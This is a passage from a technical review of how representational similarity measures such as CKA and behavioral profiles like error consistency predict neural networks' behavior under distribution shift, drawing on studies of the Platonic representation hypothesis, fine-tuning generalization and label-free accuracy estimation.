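Davari and colleagues tested this on an image classifier's representations of 10,000 training images. They had to move a single point a long way before CKA became low. Moving a whole class of images lowered CKA sooner, to nearly zero, although the same linear classifier still sorted both the original and the altered representations with more than 90 percent accuracy. They also retrained a classifier to preserve its outputs while getting the chart of CKA scores between its layers to resemble a picture they chose, such as a Christmas tree or a carrot. Accuracy started at 85.9 percent and never fell below 85.3 percent in these trials.

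These were deliberate manipulations, and Davari and colleagues accept that many applications won't run into them. But they cite earlier work that found something similar in ordinary training, where a few dominant inputs produced the high CKA among the late layers of large networks. A forecaster who relies on CKA should at least check whether the score holds up when the most extreme inputs are removed.

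### Features learned equally well but represented unequally

Training can produce large differences in variance between features even when no one intends it to. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to answer two questions about a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy question was whether one particular input was on, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. The networks learned to answer both perfectly on new lists, and they computed both answers from the last hidden layer with a final linear step.

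*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy answer nevertheless accounted for over 50 percent of the variance in that layer, and the hard answer for around 5 percent. The order of learning explains part of this gap. The networks learned the easy answer first, and its share kept growing long after they had mastered it, especially while they were learning the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard question first, the gap narrowed, but the easy answer still dominated.

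A network can also compute a hard feature in more ways. To detect that exactly one of two inputs is on, it can check that at least one is on and that they aren't both on, or it can check separately for "first without second" and "second without first". These methods produce different intermediate patterns in the hidden layer, so the variance associated with the hard feature is spread over more dimensions. When Lampinen and colleagues counted every pattern of the relevant inputs, and also trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared. A feature's frequency in the training data and its position in a sequence of outputs could also change how strongly a network represented it.

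Suppose two networks each represent an easy feature along one direction, with a variance of 50, and a hard feature along another, with a variance of 5. If both directions match across the networks, the easy feature adds 50 × 50 = 2,500 to the numerator of CKA and the hard one adds 5 × 5 = 25. If the hard directions are unrelated instead, CKA falls only from 1 to 0.99.

RSA gave misleading results on the trained networks. Networks that answered both questions looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy question and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. In another comparison, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on several hard tasks and others on several easy tasks that used the same inputs. The hard-task networks resembled each other less than they resembled the easy-task networks, which couldn't do the hard tasks.

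Two systems with a high similarity score may therefore share only the simplest or most frequent concepts, although such scores are often read as showing that the systems "share concepts" in general. A low score is also ambiguous, because two systems can both have a concept and encode it in patterns that don't line up. A claim about a particular concept needs evidence about that concept, which an overall similarity score does not provide. Lampinen and colleagues adopt a standard from earlier work in neuroscience, which requires that the concept can be read reliably from the system's activity and that changing that activity changes the behavior in the expected way.

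### Scores depend on the chosen inputs

Even a suitable score computed from finitely many inputs establishes similarity only on those inputs, unless the activity for them determines the activity for all others. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) makes this point about CKA. In a linear network like C or D, two inputs in different directions are enough to determine the rest, but this isn't guaranteed in nonlinear networks.

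Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, measured how much the choice of images matters. They computed the CKA between every pair of 64 vision models on each of 23 image collections, including everyday photographs, textures, aircraft and medical scans. Then they correlated the scores between every two collections. The average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. So pairs of models that score relatively high on one collection usually score relatively high on another, although the scores themselves can change a good deal, especially for pairs in the middle of the range.

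Consistency depended mainly on the training objective, meaning what the models had learned to do:

- Self-supervised models learn from images without labels, for example by reconstructing hidden parts. Their similarities to one another carried over best.
- Supervised models learn to name the category of an image, and their similarities carried over less well.
- Image-text models learn to match pictures with captions. They were highly similar to each other, but their similarities to supervised models were the least consistent of all.

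Architecture and model size mattered less. Ciernik and colleagues suspect that labels and captions tie a model's features to the categories it saw in training, so the features organize other images less reliably. The comparison can't fully separate the effect of the training objective from the effect of the data, because the models with the largest training sets were all image-text models.

On some image collections, notably the aircraft pictures and two sets of medical images, the similarity between models agreed poorly with their similarity on almost all the others. Someone who compared two models on everyday photographs would therefore learn least about how similar they are on specialized images, where a forecast would be most useful.

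### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that these differences shrink as models improve. Their Platonic representation hypothesis holds that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they differ in architecture, objective, training data or type of input, such as images and text. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things people perceive are shadows of a more basic reality.

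The main evidence comes from comparing vision models with language models. Researchers take about a thousand captioned photographs and give the photographs to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For each pair, they list the ten photographs nearest to its photograph in the vision model and the ten captions nearest to its caption in the language model, then count how many pairs appear in both lists. This overlap grows as the language models become more capable.

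*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) separates the claim that models converge on the statistical structure behind their observations from the claim that this convergence reveals a single underlying reality. The paper argues that the evidence so far doesn't justify moving from the first claim to the second. Forecasting behavior requires only the first. Even for that claim, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds no consensus on what the models are converging toward, though it calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming.

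In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that part of the apparent convergence comes from the way researchers measure it. Larger models have wider layers, and width raises CKA even between unrelated representations. If all the activations are independent random numbers from the same bell curve, linear CKA between two layers is roughly d / (n + d), where d is the number of neurons in each layer and n is the number of inputs. With 1,024 neurons and 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.5. Larger models also have more layers, and studies often report only the best match among all pairs of layers. Comparing more pairs raises the best score expected by chance.

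Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which caption went with which image, recomputing the best match many times, and taking a high value from these chance scores as the new zero. For example, a raw score of 0.6 with a chance threshold of 0.5 becomes (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. They then measured the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability across 204 pairs of vision and language models. After the correction, it dropped from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, but stayed near 0.85 for the overlap of nearest neighbors. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbors but not on the distances between them, and named this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

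According to Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) in *From Plato to Aristotle*, the correction can subtract more from some models than from others, because the chance level of a best match rises with the number of dimensions a model's activity effectively occupies. In one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict that drop from each model's features alone. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best match, the correction did not reverse the trend. They consider it an open question whether models converge in overall geometry.

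In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke and colleagues found that models' agreement on neighbors drops sharply on larger sets of images, and inferred that the models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop to keeping the number of neighbors fixed. The ten nearest neighbors in a set of 100,000 images are much closer together than the ten nearest in a set of 1,000, so models have to agree on finer distinctions to pick the same ones. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of neighbors along with the size of the set, agreement stayed nearly stable in several of their tests.

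*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You et al., 2026) argues that relational structure also converges on a larger scale. It compares minimum spanning trees, which join all the inputs using the shortest total length of links. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88 percent of the links that vision and language models' trees share join an input to its nearest neighbor. Much of the similarity between the trees therefore repeats the agreement on neighbors.

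How well the hypothesis holds also depends on the images. Ciernik and colleagues found many pairs of accurate models with quite different representations on ImageNet, which covers a wide range of subjects. On datasets limited to one domain, such as flowers, accurate models had similar representations.

### Why convergence on natural data leaves other behavior open

Even if the strongest version of the hypothesis were true, and all highly capable models had exactly the same distances between all natural photographs and captions, their outputs could still differ, because distances don't determine which answer a network attaches to a representation. And if their outputs also matched on natural data, they could still differ on inputs that vary in ways natural data don't. For example, networks A and B matched completely in training but gave different outputs on (1, 1).

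Whether convergence predicts anything beyond natural data depends on its cause. Researchers have attributed it to similar training data, similar objectives, greater scale and shared inductive biases. If models agree because they were trained on similar data, they could stop agreeing on inputs outside that data. A shared inductive bias could make them treat those inputs the same way, correctly or not, as in the majority-vote example. Broader training data would also extend the agreement, because fewer inputs would fall outside it. All of these causes would produce the same high similarity on familiar photographs and captions, so distinguishing them requires inputs that the training data don't cover.

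## Does representational similarity track behavior under new conditions?

Most studies that test similarity measures against behavior compute scores from familiar inputs and check whether networks with similar representations also perform alike on unfamiliar ones. A few change a network's representations and see whether its behavior changes. So far, the scores have predicted behavior on unfamiliar inputs weakly, and in some settings hardly at all, while changing the representations has greatly altered what networks do on such inputs. These findings can both be true because a score reduces the comparison between two representations to a single number, which can leave out the differences that affect behavior.

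### Deleting parts of a representation

In 2021, Ding and colleagues began by checking whether a measure responds when a representation loses information that a task needs. They split the activity of BERT's last layer into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activity varies along them. They then deleted components, starting with those with the least variation, and trained a linear classifier on what was left to tell whether a sentence from a movie review was positive or negative. With nothing deleted, the classifier was right 80 percent of the time.

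Ding and colleagues called a deletion detectable when the distance between the original and damaged representations exceeded the distance between two BERT models pretrained with different seeds.

| Measure | Components deleted before the damage was detectable | Classifier accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

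Guessing is right half the time, so the representation had lost more than half its advantage over guessing before CKA detected the loss. As with networks D and E, a few high-variance directions were enough to keep the score high.

Projection-weighted CCA, which gives more weight to the directions that account for more of a network's activity, did best here but failed a different check. Two BERT models that differ only in random seed should have similar seventh layers, but this measure put those layers further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. CKA rated the other model's seventh layer as closer than the same model's fourth or tenth layer. With Procrustes distance, the other model's seventh layer was closer only than layers four or five steps away in the same model.

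### Predicting accuracy on unfamiliar inputs

Ding and colleagues then applied their rank-correlation procedure to out-of-distribution accuracy. One set of models was the 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT whose accuracy on an unfamiliar test ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent. They had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the test, the second sentence reuses words from the first but doesn't follow from it. For example, "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" does not imply "The judge thanked the lawyer". A model that relies on shared words gets such pairs wrong.

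Another set had 100 smaller BERT models, one for each combination of ten pretraining seeds and ten fine-tuning seeds. Each was given one test involving antonyms and one involving numbers. The last set was 100 image classifiers, each trained from scratch with its own seed and tested on images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as added noise or altered contrast. Ding and colleagues used familiar inputs to compute all the distances. The table gives Spearman correlations between distance and accuracy gap, averaged over layers.

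| What differs between the models | Unfamiliar test | Procrustes distance | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading shared words | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Training seed (images) | Corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | not computable |

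Kendall's tau can be converted to the share of pairs a measure puts in the right order, which would be 50 percent by chance. For Procrustes distance, tau was 0.40 on the test with misleading words, or about 70 percent of pairs in the right order. On the corrupted images, tau was 0.06, or about 53 percent.

The result for fine-tuning seeds is still notable because the distances, computed only from sentences that all 100 models handled about equally well, were related to how the models treated misleading ones. Distances computed the same way from familiar text also tracked how well a linear classifier could use different BERT layers, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.91, though layers at different depths differ far more than two training runs do.

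Ding and colleagues suggest that the correlation nearly vanished in the other sets because accuracy varied less there, which leaves less to predict, and because it is harder to account for two sources of random variation at once. Pretraining offers a more specific explanation. All 100 models in the first set were fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, so any difference between their representations arose while they were learning the task. Separately pretrained networks also differ in many ways unrelated to the task, as we would expect from Braun and colleagues' work on optimal weights, and the distance between their representations includes these differences.

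A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a distance is the sum of a part that determines the accuracy gap and an unrelated part. If the unrelated part has twice the variance of the relevant part, the distance has a correlation of 1/√3, or about 0.58, with the accuracy gap. If the relevant part stays the same but the unrelated part has 20 times its variance, the correlation drops to 1/√21, or about 0.22.

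The data fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the first set also had larger models and a different test. A cleaner experiment would vary only the pretraining seed. If the explanation is right, similarity scores are most informative about models with a recent common ancestor, and would be less informative about the 79 question-forming models, which had different seeds from the start of training.

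Newer measures are designed to remove some of the irrelevant variation. Photographs with similar pixels tend to have similar representations in almost any network, whatever it has learned. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) adjusts CKA for this similarity between inputs. For 50 image classifiers trained from different starting weights, the adjusted score tracked accuracy on corrupted images better than ordinary CKA did at all five levels of corruption, especially the three most severe.

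*From Layers to Networks* instead uses a measure, AD-CKA, that combines several layers. It turns each layer's table of similarities into a random walk that tends to step between inputs the layer represents alike. The walk takes one step in each layer in turn, so pairs of inputs that look alike in only one layer count for less. On the 100 models with varied pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, AD-CKA reached correlations of 0.41 on the antonym test and 0.20 on the number test, compared with 0.24 and 0.12 for the best of the three older measures. AD-CKA orders a pair of models correctly about 65 percent of the time for antonyms and 57 percent for numbers.

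### What the ReSi benchmark adds

Ding and colleagues compared only a few measures. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 24 measures with six tests, using 14 network architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs (sets of linked items, such as papers that cite each other).

| Test | What a good measure should do | Inputs used for the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | Give larger distances to models whose accuracies differ more | Ordinary test data |
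| Output difference | Give larger distances to models whose individual answers differ more | Ordinary test data |
| Random labels | Separate models by how many of their training labels were random | Ordinary test data |
| Shortcuts | Separate models by how reliable a planted clue was in training | Test data with random clues |
| Augmentation | Separate models by how much altered data they saw in training | Ordinary test data |
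| Layer order | Rate nearby layers as more alike than distant ones | Ordinary test data |

None of the six tests scores a measure by how well it predicts accuracy on shifted data. Only the first two involve the models' behavior, and they use familiar inputs. A measure could therefore score highest on the benchmark and still be useless for predicting behavior under new conditions. Poor results on familiar inputs would still be a bad sign, since behavior there should be easier to predict.

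The results are uneven. Averaged over all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. For ten BERT models trained to judge movie reviews, correlations between the 24 measures and differences in accuracy ranged from −0.38 to 0.35, and CKA's was −0.06. CKA tracked differences in the models' output probabilities much better, with a correlation of 0.48.

The shortcut test comes closest to the problem of unfamiliar conditions. Groups of models were trained on data containing an artificial clue to the right label. The clue was correct for every training example in some groups and for fewer examples in others. A model that relies on such a clue will fail when the clue stops being reliable. CKA, RSA and Procrustes distance all separated the groups perfectly for ResNet18, an image classifier. For BERT, CKA scored only 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation,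 and the best measures, which compare nearest neighbors, scored 0.64. However, the comparison used inputs on which the clue was random, and someone who didn't know about the clue wouldn't have such inputs.

*From Layers to Networks* also reported results on the two prediction tests in 2026. For BERT, AD-CKA raised the best correlation with accuracy difference from 0.35 to 0.43. For SmolLM2, a larger language model, a related measure raised the best correlation with output difference from 0.57 to 0.74. But for BERT, the new measures' correlations with output difference reached only about 0.40, compared with 0.56 for an older neighbor-based measure. For four image classifiers, the best correlations with accuracy difference were between 0.18 and 0.38.

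The best choice of layers also depended on the test. Layers spread throughout the network worked best for predicting accuracy in language models, and the deepest layers worked best for predicting individual outputs. A forecaster would have to choose the layers before seeing the results.

### Similar representations where models disagree

Even on familiar images, the similarity of networks' representations and of their answers can change in opposite directions. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* studies networks trained to withstand adversarial examples, images with small changes chosen to cause mistakes. Jones and colleagues proposed in 2022 that such training makes networks converge, so that studying one robust network would reveal much about all the others.

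On ImageNet, more robust networks had more similar representations according to four measures, but they gave the same answer less often. On ordinary images from two other datasets, only the neighbor-based measure showed a significant trend with robustness.

The disagreements came largely from the final layer, which turns representations into answers. The researchers replaced that layer in each robust network with a new one trained on the same representations. The networks then agreed with each other more often, even though the new layers were less accurate, which would normally reduce agreement because there are more ways to be wrong than right. Like the two small networks that share the hidden unit x₁ but output x₁ and −x₁, these networks had learned to use their representations differently, although the representations supported similar answers.

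Global measures such as CKA also scored these networks' representations as *more* similar on the images where their answers differed. Using such a score to predict which images two networks would treat alike would tend to pick the wrong ones. The neighbor-based measure correctly showed higher similarity where the answers agreed, but the difference was less than one neighbor per image, which is too small to flag individual disagreements. Another drawback of local measures is that their scores depend more on which images are in the sample, as *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* found when comparing local and global versions of CKA.

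The robustness study also tested images unlike any photograph. The researchers took a picture of one class and adjusted its pixels until a network represented it almost exactly as it represented a target picture of another class. The altered picture contains the features this network uses to recognize the target but lacks many that usually accompany them. A second network will treat the altered picture like the target only if it relies on similar features. As robustness increased, agreement between networks rose on the altered pictures but fell on ordinary photographs, so the trend on photographs was a poor guide even to the direction of the trend on the altered pictures.

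### Measuring one network instead of comparing two

A property of a single network's representations might predict how well it will cope with new conditions, without comparing it to another network. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked for such properties in image classifiers.

They treat the representations of all images in one class as a cloud of points, called a class manifold. To see how easy two clouds are to tell apart, imagine keeping only a few randomly chosen directions of the representation. The critical number N is the smallest number of directions that lets a flat boundary separate the clouds at least half the time. It depends on three properties of the clouds:

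N = P × D / (Ψ × (1 + 1/R²))

P is the number of clouds. The effective dimension D is roughly the number of directions a cloud spreads in, with extra weight on the points that matter most for drawing a boundary. The radius R is the cloud's spread relative to the distance of its center. The utility Ψ lies between 0 and 1. It is low when a network has compressed its clouds inefficiently, and it approaches 0 as each cloud collapses to a point.

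For two clouds with D = 10, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, N is 20 / 1.8, or about 11. If D falls to 8, N falls to about 9, so the familiar classes become easier to separate. But Chou and colleagues found that among networks with similar accuracy on familiar classes, low dimension and low utility were associated with worse performance on new classes. They interpret this to mean that an overcompressed network has specialized in the features that distinguish its training classes and lost others that new classes would require.

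Chou and colleagues found the pattern by training networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, while varying the architecture, optimizer and training settings. All the networks reached at least 99 percent accuracy on the training images and between 88 and 95 percent on new images of the same classes. The researchers then froze each network and trained a new linear layer on its representations to recognize other classes. Dimension and utility on the original classes consistently predicted the new layer's accuracy, but accuracy on the original classes did not.

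A more realistic trial used 20 architectures from the software library PyTorch, which offers two sets of trained weights for each. The newer set always has higher accuracy on ImageNet. Chou and colleagues chose the set with higher dimension and utility, and made no prediction when one set had higher dimension and the other had higher utility. This left 14 architectures, which they tested on nine new datasets. Of the 126 predictions, 92 (73 percent) were right. Choosing the set with higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37 percent of the time across all 20 architectures.

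These 126 predictions are not independent, though. The older weights did better in 85 comparisons, so always choosing them would have been right 67 percent of the time. The rule's seven additional successes all come from WideResNet, the one architecture for which it favored the newer weights. Of the two largest vision transformers, the rule was right on only one of the nine datasets for one and four for the other. The trial is good evidence that higher ImageNet accuracy can go with worse transfer, but weaker evidence that dimension and utility can predict when this will happen.

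The markers also don't apply to every kind of shift. Accuracy on clean pictures was the best predictor of performance on corrupted pictures of the original classes. Untrained networks have very high dimension and generalize poorly, so the rule makes sense only for networks that have learned the original task about equally well. The new-class trials measured how well a new layer could use the representations, which is different from what the original network would do unchanged. When Chou and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks, the older and newer weights eventually performed about equally well, although the older ones sometimes learned faster at first.

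### The pretraining lottery

Even a strong correlation doesn't show that representations cause the behavior. Both could depend on something else, such as how long a network trained. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested for causation by replacing one network's representations with another's. They studied how far a skill learned in fine-tuning extends beyond the fine-tuning examples.

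Yang and Park built a miniature world from the locations of 5,175 cities. Each city has a code, and the pretraining text consists of geometric facts such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", which is the distance between two cities. The text never states where the cities are, so a network has to build something like a map from the relations between them. They pretrained a small six-layer Transformer on this text 278 times, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data.

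They then fine-tuned every network on a new task. The network was given four cities and had to state the angle between the line joining the first two and the line joining the last two. In the fine-tuning examples, either all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The out-of-distribution test mixed cities from the two groups. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the true angle.

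The final pretraining losses of all 278 networks were within 5 percent of each other, but their accuracy on mixed groups ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Always giving the most common angle would score 0.10. Networks whose pretraining text never related the two groups scored up to 0.20, so Yang and Park counted a network as generalizing only if it scored above 0.205. By this standard, 216 of the 278 did not generalize, and only three networks reached 0.40. Most networks did well on new examples within a group whether or not they generalized, with a median accuracy of 0.89.

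The pretraining seed affected accuracy on mixed groups much more than the fine-tuning seed did. When Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 of the networks, chosen at random, ten times each, differences between pretraining seeds accounted for 74 percent of the variance in that accuracy. No particular starting weights or data order produced a good score by itself. Yang and Park crossed the starting weights of ten runs with the data orders of the same ten runs, and a run's original score did not predict how well its starting weights or its data order would do in a new combination.

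Identifying the best networks in advance was difficult. Yang and Park tried several predictors on the pretrained networks. The last column shows how many of the 15 best networks (those scoring at least 0.30) were among the 27 that each predictor ranked highest. Picking 27 at random would find one or two of these 15.

| Predictor | Correlation with accuracy on mixed groups | Best networks among the top 27 |
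|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | −0.41 | 2 |
| Summaries of the representation's geometry | 0.16 or weaker | 2 or 3 |
| How well a linear probe can read the new task's answer | 0.32 | 7 |

The geometric summaries included the participation ratio, a measure of dimension that had been a strong predictor in Chou and colleagues' image classifiers. The two studies used different data and architectures. Chou and colleagues also kept the representations frozen after measuring them, whereas Yang and Park's fine-tuning could reshape them. Evidently, we can't assume that a geometric property that predicts success in one setting will do so in another.

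### Replacing the representation

Yang and Park tested whether a good map was enough for good generalization by adding a signal computed from each city's true coordinates to the network's internal activity throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy on mixed groups rose from 0.17 to 0.90. The signal might have helped just by giving each city a consistent label, so in a control they shuffled the coordinates, which gave each city a fixed but wrong location. These networks still learned the fine-tuning examples, but their accuracy on mixed groups stayed at 0.17, so the improvement depended on the signal's geometry. These experiments used a separate version of the setup, so their scores can be compared with each other but only roughly with the others.

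Yang and Park then copied a representation that a network had learned by itself. They took one of the three best networks as the teacher and two poor ones as recipients. During some additional pretraining on ordinary text, they pulled the recipient's activity in the fifth layer toward the teacher's by minimizing

‖h(x) − h_teacher(x)‖²

where h(x) is the list of activations for the text x. They then fine-tuned the recipient on the angle task while keeping this pull in place. The teacher had never learned the angle task, so it could not pass on any answers.

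For comparison, they instead trained the recipient to match the teacher's output probabilities for the next symbol. They also tried both methods on a network whose pretraining text contained no facts relating the Americas to the rest of the world. The table shows accuracy on mixed groups.

| Treatment | Poor network 1 | Poor network 2 | Network pretrained on separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
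| Copying the teacher's outputs | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Copying the teacher's representation | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

Copying the outputs did make the networks behave more like the teacher on ordinary text. The two poor networks' KL divergence from the teacher fell by more than half, and their agreement with its top choice of next symbol rose from 81 percent to 83 and 84 percent. But their accuracy on mixed groups didn't improve, even when Yang and Park gave the copying five times as much weight. For these networks, greater output similarity on familiar text didn't predict improvement at extending a new skill.

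Networks pretrained on separate groups were not helped by additional training on facts that relate the two groups. None of the 25 fine-tuning runs after that training scored above 0.205. Copying the representation gave these networks a joint map that they had not built from the facts alone.

The pull toward the teacher had to continue during fine-tuning for the benefit to last. When Yang and Park removed it, the first poor network's score rose to 0.20 and then fell back to 0.13, because ordinary fine-tuning reshaped the representation it had copied. Holding a poor network's *own* representation in place did not help, with scores of about 0.10, so the benefit depended on which representation was preserved.

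If the recipient acquires the teacher's ability to generalize, better teachers should produce better recipients. Yang and Park used 274 of the networks in turn as teachers for the same poor recipient. The recipient's accuracy had a correlation of 0.70 with the teacher's own accuracy after fine-tuning that penalized rapid changes to the representation. In a smaller trial with 29 teachers, the teacher's accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning did not predict the recipient's gains (the correlation was −0.21). Ordinary fine-tuning can damage a good representation, so a network's accuracy afterward depends on both how good its representation was and how much of it survived.

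Constrained fine-tuning also predicted which individual networks would generalize. A network with a poor map could no longer fit the familiar examples by reshaping its representation, so accuracy on those examples separated the networks that generalized from those that did not, with an AUC-ROC of 0.95. Fine-tuning each network takes more computation than calculating a similarity score, but it requires no examples from mixed groups, so it meets the condition that a predictor should not need the new inputs.

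### How close a copy has to be

The copied networks matched their teacher far more closely than a high CKA score requires. CKA ignores rotations, so two networks can have a perfect score even if no neuron in one behaves like its counterpart in the other. Yang and Park's method matches the activity of each neuron, including its scale, and gives minor features more weight than CKA does. In the earlier example, the easy feature has a variance of 50 and the hard feature has a variance of 5. If two networks match on the easy feature but their hard features are unrelated, CKA falls by only 1 percent. The average squared difference is 10, which is 9 percent of the 110 it would be if both features were unrelated.

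The experiment therefore shows that representations can determine how a network generalizes after fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that a high CKA score between two networks would predict similar generalization. It also doesn't identify which property of the representation is responsible. A rotated copy of the teacher's map might have worked just as well, since the recipient's later layers could learn to use it, but the method never produces one.

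The main results come from one small architecture in an artificial world with a single correct map, and real text has nothing so simple for a representation to match. Yang and Park therefore repeated the copying experiment with Pythia, a family of language models. Ten Pythia pretraining runs with different seeds are publicly available at each of two sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters (adjustable weights).

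The models were fine-tuned on facts about 400 invented people, 60 invented cities and 20 invented countries. These facts stated which city each person lives in and which country each city is in. For 240 of the people, the training text also included questions about which country they live in. The test asked the same question about the other 160, so the model had to combine two facts that it had only seen separately. Guessing would be right 5 percent of the time.

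| Treatment | Accuracy, 160 million parameters |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.22 |
| Holding the model's own representation in place | 0.26 |
| Copying a stronger run's representation | 0.40 |

At the larger size, Yang and Park tested two teachers and two recipients, with copying at several layers and strengths. In the deep layers, copying outperformed holding the recipient's own representation in place in 22 of 24 settings. One recipient's score rose from 0.28 to between 0.47 and 0.56, and the other's from 0.37 to between 0.48 and 0.55. One of the teachers scored only 0.30 after ordinary fine-tuning, so its recipients outperformed it. As in the artificial world, a model's performance did not always reflect the quality of its representation.

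The results depended on the layer's depth. At layer 2 of the smaller model's 12 layers and layer 16 of the larger model's 24, copying added little beyond holding the representation in place. At layer 12 of the larger model, strong copying did worse, at 0.28 against 0.40. Copying outputs again helped little. It brought agreement with the teacher on the next token (a word or piece of a word) to between 92 and 96 percent, but accuracy on the held-out people stayed close to its level after ordinary fine-tuning.

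## Matching outputs and matching mistakes

Yang and Park could copy one network's representation into another because they had both networks' weights. People outside an AI company usually have only a system's answers. A behavioral profile is a record of what a system does on a fixed set of inputs, such as its answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Anyone who can send inputs to a system can build its profile, whatever its architecture, and the same method works for people.

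A profile of outputs or mistakes reflects every step from input to answer, including the last, which representational measures leave out. A match on familiar inputs can still mislead. In one case, a student model trained to copy a teacher's outputs did not gain the teacher's ability to generalize. Profiles have done best at predicting averages, such as a model's accuracy after a distribution shift or how often it complies with harmful requests.

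### Agreement, error consistency and distance

Raw agreement is the share of inputs on which two systems give the same answer. It can be measured without knowing the correct answers, but it largely reflects accuracy, since two very accurate models agree on most items even if their mistakes are unrelated.

To correct for this, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted a statistic from the social sciences and called it error consistency. It treats every response as simply right or wrong, and counts a match when both systems are right or both are wrong. If two systems have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their mistakes are unrelated, the expected share of matches is

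c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency compares the observed share, c_obs, with this:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Two models with 80 percent accuracy should both be right or both be wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of items by chance. If they actually match in this way on 75 percent, their error consistency is (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.22. A score of 1 means they miss exactly the same items, and a negative score means they tend to miss different ones. The score is noisy on small samples. With 160 images, as in two of Geirhos and colleagues' experiments, two unrelated models with this accuracy would usually score between about −0.15 and 0.15.

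Geirhos and colleagues tested sixteen image classifiers on pictures unlike their training photographs, such as silhouettes and line drawings. The networks' mistakes were more alike than different people's mistakes were, but had little in common with people's. A high similarity score does not prove that two systems work in the same way. Quicksort and mergesort, for example, sort a list by different procedures but always produce the same result. A low score is more informative, because systems that use the same strategy should find the same items difficult.

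Free-text answers rarely match word for word, so researchers can use a separate model to turn each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that places responses with similar meanings close together. The distance between two systems is the square root of the average squared distance between their embedded responses to the same prompts. If two systems' responses are 0.3 apart on one prompt and 0.4 apart on another, the overall distance is √((0.09 + 0.16) / 2), or about 0.35. This comparison also doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but the result depends on which responses the embedding model places close together.

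### Estimating accuracy without labels

Miller and colleagues found that, for many common distribution shifts, models' accuracy after the shift is close to a linear function of their accuracy before it. Someone who knows the line can use it to estimate a new model's accuracy after the shift. But fitting the line requires correct labels for some of the shifted inputs, and these are often expensive.

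Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, discovered a way around this. When the accuracies of neural networks fall on a line, the agreement between pairs of those networks falls on almost the same line, and measuring agreement takes no labels. The method has four steps:

1. Run several networks on familiar inputs and on unlabeled inputs from the new source.
2. For each pair of networks, measure agreement on both sets of inputs.
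3. Fit a line that gives agreement on the new inputs as a function of agreement on the familiar ones.
4. Use the same line to convert each network's accuracy on familiar inputs into an estimate of its accuracy on the new ones.

The fit is better on the probit scale, which replaces a percentage with the point on a standard bell curve that has that percentage of the curve below it. On this scale 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 97.7 percent becomes about 2, so differences near 100 percent count for more. Here is an invented example with two pairs of networks:

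| | Familiar inputs | Probit | New inputs | Probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of pair 1 | 90% | 1.28 | 77% | 0.74 |
| Agreement of pair 2 | 96% | 1.75 | 86% | 1.08 |

The line through these points has a slope of about 0.73 and an intercept of about −0.19. A network with 93 percent accuracy on familiar inputs has a probit of 1.48. Its predicted probit on the new inputs is 0.73 × 1.48 − 0.19, or about 0.89, which corresponds to an accuracy of 81 percent.

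Baek and colleagues tested the idea on hundreds of networks and more than 20 shifts, five of which are in the table. R² is the share of variation that the line accounts for. The last column gives the average error of a refined version of the method that also uses each network's agreement with the others.

| New inputs | R², accuracy | R², agreement | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement | Error (points) |
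|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A re-collected version of ImageNet | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 2.1 |
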